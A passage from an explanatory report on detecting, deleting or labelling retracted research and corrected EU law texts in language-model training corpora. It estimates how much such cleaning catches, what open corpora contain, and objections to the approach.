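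3. **Search for similar text.** Starting from a matched copy, or from the publisher's version if the corpus has none, the program looks for near-duplicates at other addresses. Idahl and colleagues found that 2.8% of their web pages had an address in common with the German part of FineWeb2, a large web corpus, while 5.1% had a possible match by text. The text matches are only candidates, so the developer would need to check them before deleting anything.
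4. **Delete, replace or label each copy.** This step should leave retraction notices and articles about the retraction in the corpus.
5. **Keep a record and run it again.** With a record of each text's addresses, capture dates and versions, like the one Idahl and colleagues keep, a developer can find a newly retracted paper without rebuilding the corpus. The median ear, nose and throat paper was retracted a year after publication, but one took 29 years, so every release will contain papers that journals have yet to retract.

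### How much would it catch?

Suppose a corpus contains three full copies of each of 1,000 retracted papers with findings that later evidence contradicts. The lists include 90% of the papers, and 40% of the copies carry a DOI. The similar-text search finds 80% of the remaining copies of listed papers.

Other texts repeat the findings too. Hsiao and Schneider's averages imply that about 22 papers cite each retracted biomedical paper. If the corpus contains a third of those, and about half of that third state the finding, it contains roughly four such papers for each retracted paper. Suppose it also contains two news stories or health pages that repeat the finding for each retracted paper.

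| Texts that state a retracted finding | In the corpus | Found by DOI | Found by similar text | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of papers on the lists | 2,700 | 1,080 | 1,296 | 324 |
| Copies of papers missing from the lists | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Later papers and reviews | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |
| News stories and health pages | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| All texts | 9,000 | 1,080 | 1,296 | 6,624 |

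Matching by DOI alone finds 36% of the copies, and adding the text search raises this to 79%. But the procedure finds only 26% of texts that state a retracted finding. Even with complete lists and a DOI on every copy, it would find a third of those texts.

In the earlier velorin example, 950 texts gave the old answer and 50 gave the corrected one. Removing 26% of the texts with the old answer would leave about 700 of them, raising the corrected answer's share from 5% to only about 7%. A model that follows these proportions would still almost always say that velorin works. The procedure would help much more with a rarely cited paper, since most texts stating its finding would be copies of the paper itself.

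Citation links could help with the later papers and reviews. Tesseract Academy collected 176,623 citations to 391 of the most cited retracted works and found that 43,683 were made after the retraction. It proposes a warning on every citing paper, with a stronger one if the citation came after the retraction. It argues that scientific papers need the kind of service American lawyers have had since 1873, when Frank Shepard began selling gummed labels that listed which later cases had overruled or criticised a decision. RELX, which now owns both Shepard's and the publisher Elsevier, reports that its legal AI assistant uses Shepard's data.

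A paper can cite a study without stating or endorsing its finding, so a person or another language model would still have to read the passage. Deleting the whole document would often be excessive. If one of the 19 trials in a review is retracted, the developer could remove or annotate the affected passages and keep the rest. Most news stories and health pages don't cite papers in a form that a program can follow, so finding them requires searching for the claim in all its wordings.

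### What the open corpora contain

Retracted papers don't seem to have been routinely removed from peS2o, the collection of academic papers in Dolma. Gracia searched version 2 for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 and estimates that it contains about 12,200 of them, or one in three. For health and biology, the share was 48%. In a checked sample, 79% of the retracted papers had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus. peS2o is derived from a larger collection, S2ORC, so the same papers were probably there too. An AI model did the checking, and the first test of the matching rule fell short of Gracia's standard, but a few bad matches couldn't explain an estimate this large.

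Journals retracted the papers in the unlearning benchmark after 2024, when Dolma already existed, so only a later update could have removed or marked them. A developer who takes papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, can at least look up each paper's current status in PubMed.

Recent documentation gives little sign that developers carry corrections into their training data. The 2025 description of Olmo 3's data mentions no filter for retractions. For RefinedGAW, released in October 2026, Idahl and colleagues gave every document 18 labels, including content quality and time-sensitivity, but no label records a retraction or correction. Outsiders can't check most commercial models because the developers don't release the corpus. Chauhan proposes mandatory disclosure of training corpora for AI systems that do scientific research.

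Official corrections to laws also go unused. The EU publishes corrections to its acts, along with consolidated versions that include them. Gracia looked for corrected passages in EurlexResources, a dataset used to train legal models, and found 1,989 of 2,082 (95.5%) still in their erroneous form. A search of 337,204 of its documents found no correction notices. Many of the errors were minor, but in a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope. For example, one directive required records to be kept for at least two years, but the French version gave the period as one year.

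Gracia confirmed that at least 124 of 1,764 corrected EU errors appeared in the French and Italian parts of FineWeb2, 113 of them on pages outside EU websites. The EU's consolidated text could replace the old version in a legal dataset, but it wouldn't fix those pages.

### Deleting or labelling?

Filtering out documents marked "RETRACTED:" could make a corpus worse by deleting the marked copies of a paper and keeping the unmarked ones. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that 98 of 120 papers were clearly labelled as retracted in at least one public version, but not necessarily in all of them. A developer who wants to delete every copy of a retracted paper therefore has to use the marked copy to find the unmarked ones.

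Thorough deletion gives a model fewer chances to learn the old finding. But if the retraction notice is deleted too, the model doesn't learn about the retraction, and it still learns from the health sites left in the corpus that velorin works.

Labels keep that information, and they work well when a model reads them in its input. In October 2026, Gracia showed five open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium 3.5, both versions of 59 corrected passages from EU law and asked which version applied.

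| What the model saw | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53.4% |
| The passages and the name of the act | 53.4% |
| The passages, the act's name, and labels giving each version's date and status | 92.9% |

Without labels, the models mostly chose by position. The four larger ones answered "B" 82% to 95% of the time, regardless of which version was in that position. With labels, those four chose the corrected version at least 99% of the time, but Mistral 7B did so only 65% of the time. This was an easy test, since one passage was explicitly labeled as the correction.

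Labels in training data are less dependable. Slocum and colleagues' warnings mostly failed to stop models from learning false claims, though Li and colleagues' model learned to prefer one group of newspapers to another.

In the experiment that paired false facts with tags, the training loss excluded the tag, which points to a way of keeping retracted text without rewarding the model for reproducing it. The developer could put the retracted paper in the model's input, followed by a note explaining the retraction, and calculate the loss on the note alone. If N is the set of positions of the note's tokens, training would lower

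−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t in N.

The model would read the old finding but learn to predict only the note. This might still fail if a user asks about velorin without showing the model the paper. The note, like any retraction notice, should also give the replacement result if there is one.

The best treatment probably depends on why the old text is wrong or out of date. The table sets out one possible policy.

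| Case | Old copies | What the corpus should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or unreliable results | Delete | The notice and articles that explain it |
| Paper retracted and republished | Replace | The corrected paper and a note of what changed |
| Duplicate publication | Delete the extra paper | The original paper |
| Superseded guideline | Label with the dates it applied | Both versions |
| Reinstated paper | Keep | The paper and its history |

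Labelling has better support for superseded guidelines than for retractions, given Yamamoto and Kawahara's results with dated facts.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

After cleaning a corpus, a developer needs to check what the search missed. Infini-gram, a tool that indexes a corpus, can count how often an exact phrase appears in it. Vladika and colleagues used it on the Dolma corpus and found the name of Cochrane's journal 144,493 times.

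OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from a model's answer instead. It looks for long passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the model's training data, then shows the documents that contain them. If a model repeated the velorin finding after cleaning, the tool could lead the developer to a health site that the procedure had missed, but only if the model reused the site's wording. A search for "velorin halves the length of migraines" wouldn't find "attacks ended twice as fast in patients taking velorin".

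A match also doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The same sentence may appear on hundreds of pages, or the model may have learned the claim from paraphrases. Gracia compared a legal language model with the general model it was built from, expecting the legal one to favour the uncorrected wording in its training data. The legal model preferred the erroneous passage in 53.0% of pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. So there was no sign that the extra training on legal text had made the model more likely to repeat the errors.

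Tracing is still useful for finding documents to check. The developer has to train a model without those documents to learn whether deleting them changes the answer, which could be affordable with a small model.

### Objections to cleaning the corpus

Removing every retracted paper would leave most unreliable research in the corpus. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the University of Regensburg, notes that journals have retracted only about 0.02% to 0.04% of all articles, and argues that 40% to over 80% of the rest may be unreliable. Most unreliable research would remain even if that estimate is far too high. But a known error is worth fixing if the fix takes little work, and a few retracted findings have influenced many reviews and guidelines. Chauhan also proposes adding databases of null results (studies that found no effect), which could help with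 false findings that no journal has retracted.

The cost depends on how thoroughly a developer searches its data. Matching a list of 68,000 papers costs little, and many developers already search for near-duplicates. Reading every document for paraphrased claims is more expensive. Idahl and colleagues used a small language model to label their 122 million documents, which took about 2,000 hours on H100 chips. At the same rate, the 9.7 billion web documents left after deduplication for Olmo 3 would take about 160,000 hours. At $2 an hour, that is $320,000, or about 12% of the estimated cost of training and evaluating the largest Olmo 3 model. A developer could spend much less by reading only documents that mention the subject of a retracted paper.

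Journals can also retract papers wrongly. Retraction Watch lists 160 reinstatements, according to Tesseract Academy. A dataset linked to *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* tracks papers that Crossref marked as retracted in April 2023 but not in July 2024. Reinstatements are rare compared with 68,000 retractions. A developer who archives deleted papers can restore them in the next release, but a model trained in the meantime would still lack them.

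A more serious problem is that publishers retract papers at different rates. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found 320 retractions per 10,000 publications at Hindawi and about four at Elsevier. Tesseract Academy points out that Elsevier's low rate could mean better papers or more reluctance to retract. A corpus cleaned with retraction lists would lose a much larger share of some publishers' papers than of others', and the remaining papers would not all have faced the same scrutiny. Developers therefore shouldn't treat the absence of a retraction as evidence that a paper is sound.

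Someone also has to decide what is false. For retracted papers, a developer can rely on the journal's decision instead of judging the science. Disputed news stories often have no such authority, and a government or company could press a developer to delete accurate reporting that it dislikes. Labelling is less risky than deletion because a label can record who said what. Tesseract Academy's data format stores each retraction as a dated statement from a named register, with its original wording, and allows conflicting statements from different registers. A corpus could treat fact-checks the same way, recording which organisation rated a claim false and when, while keeping the original story and any reply from its publisher.
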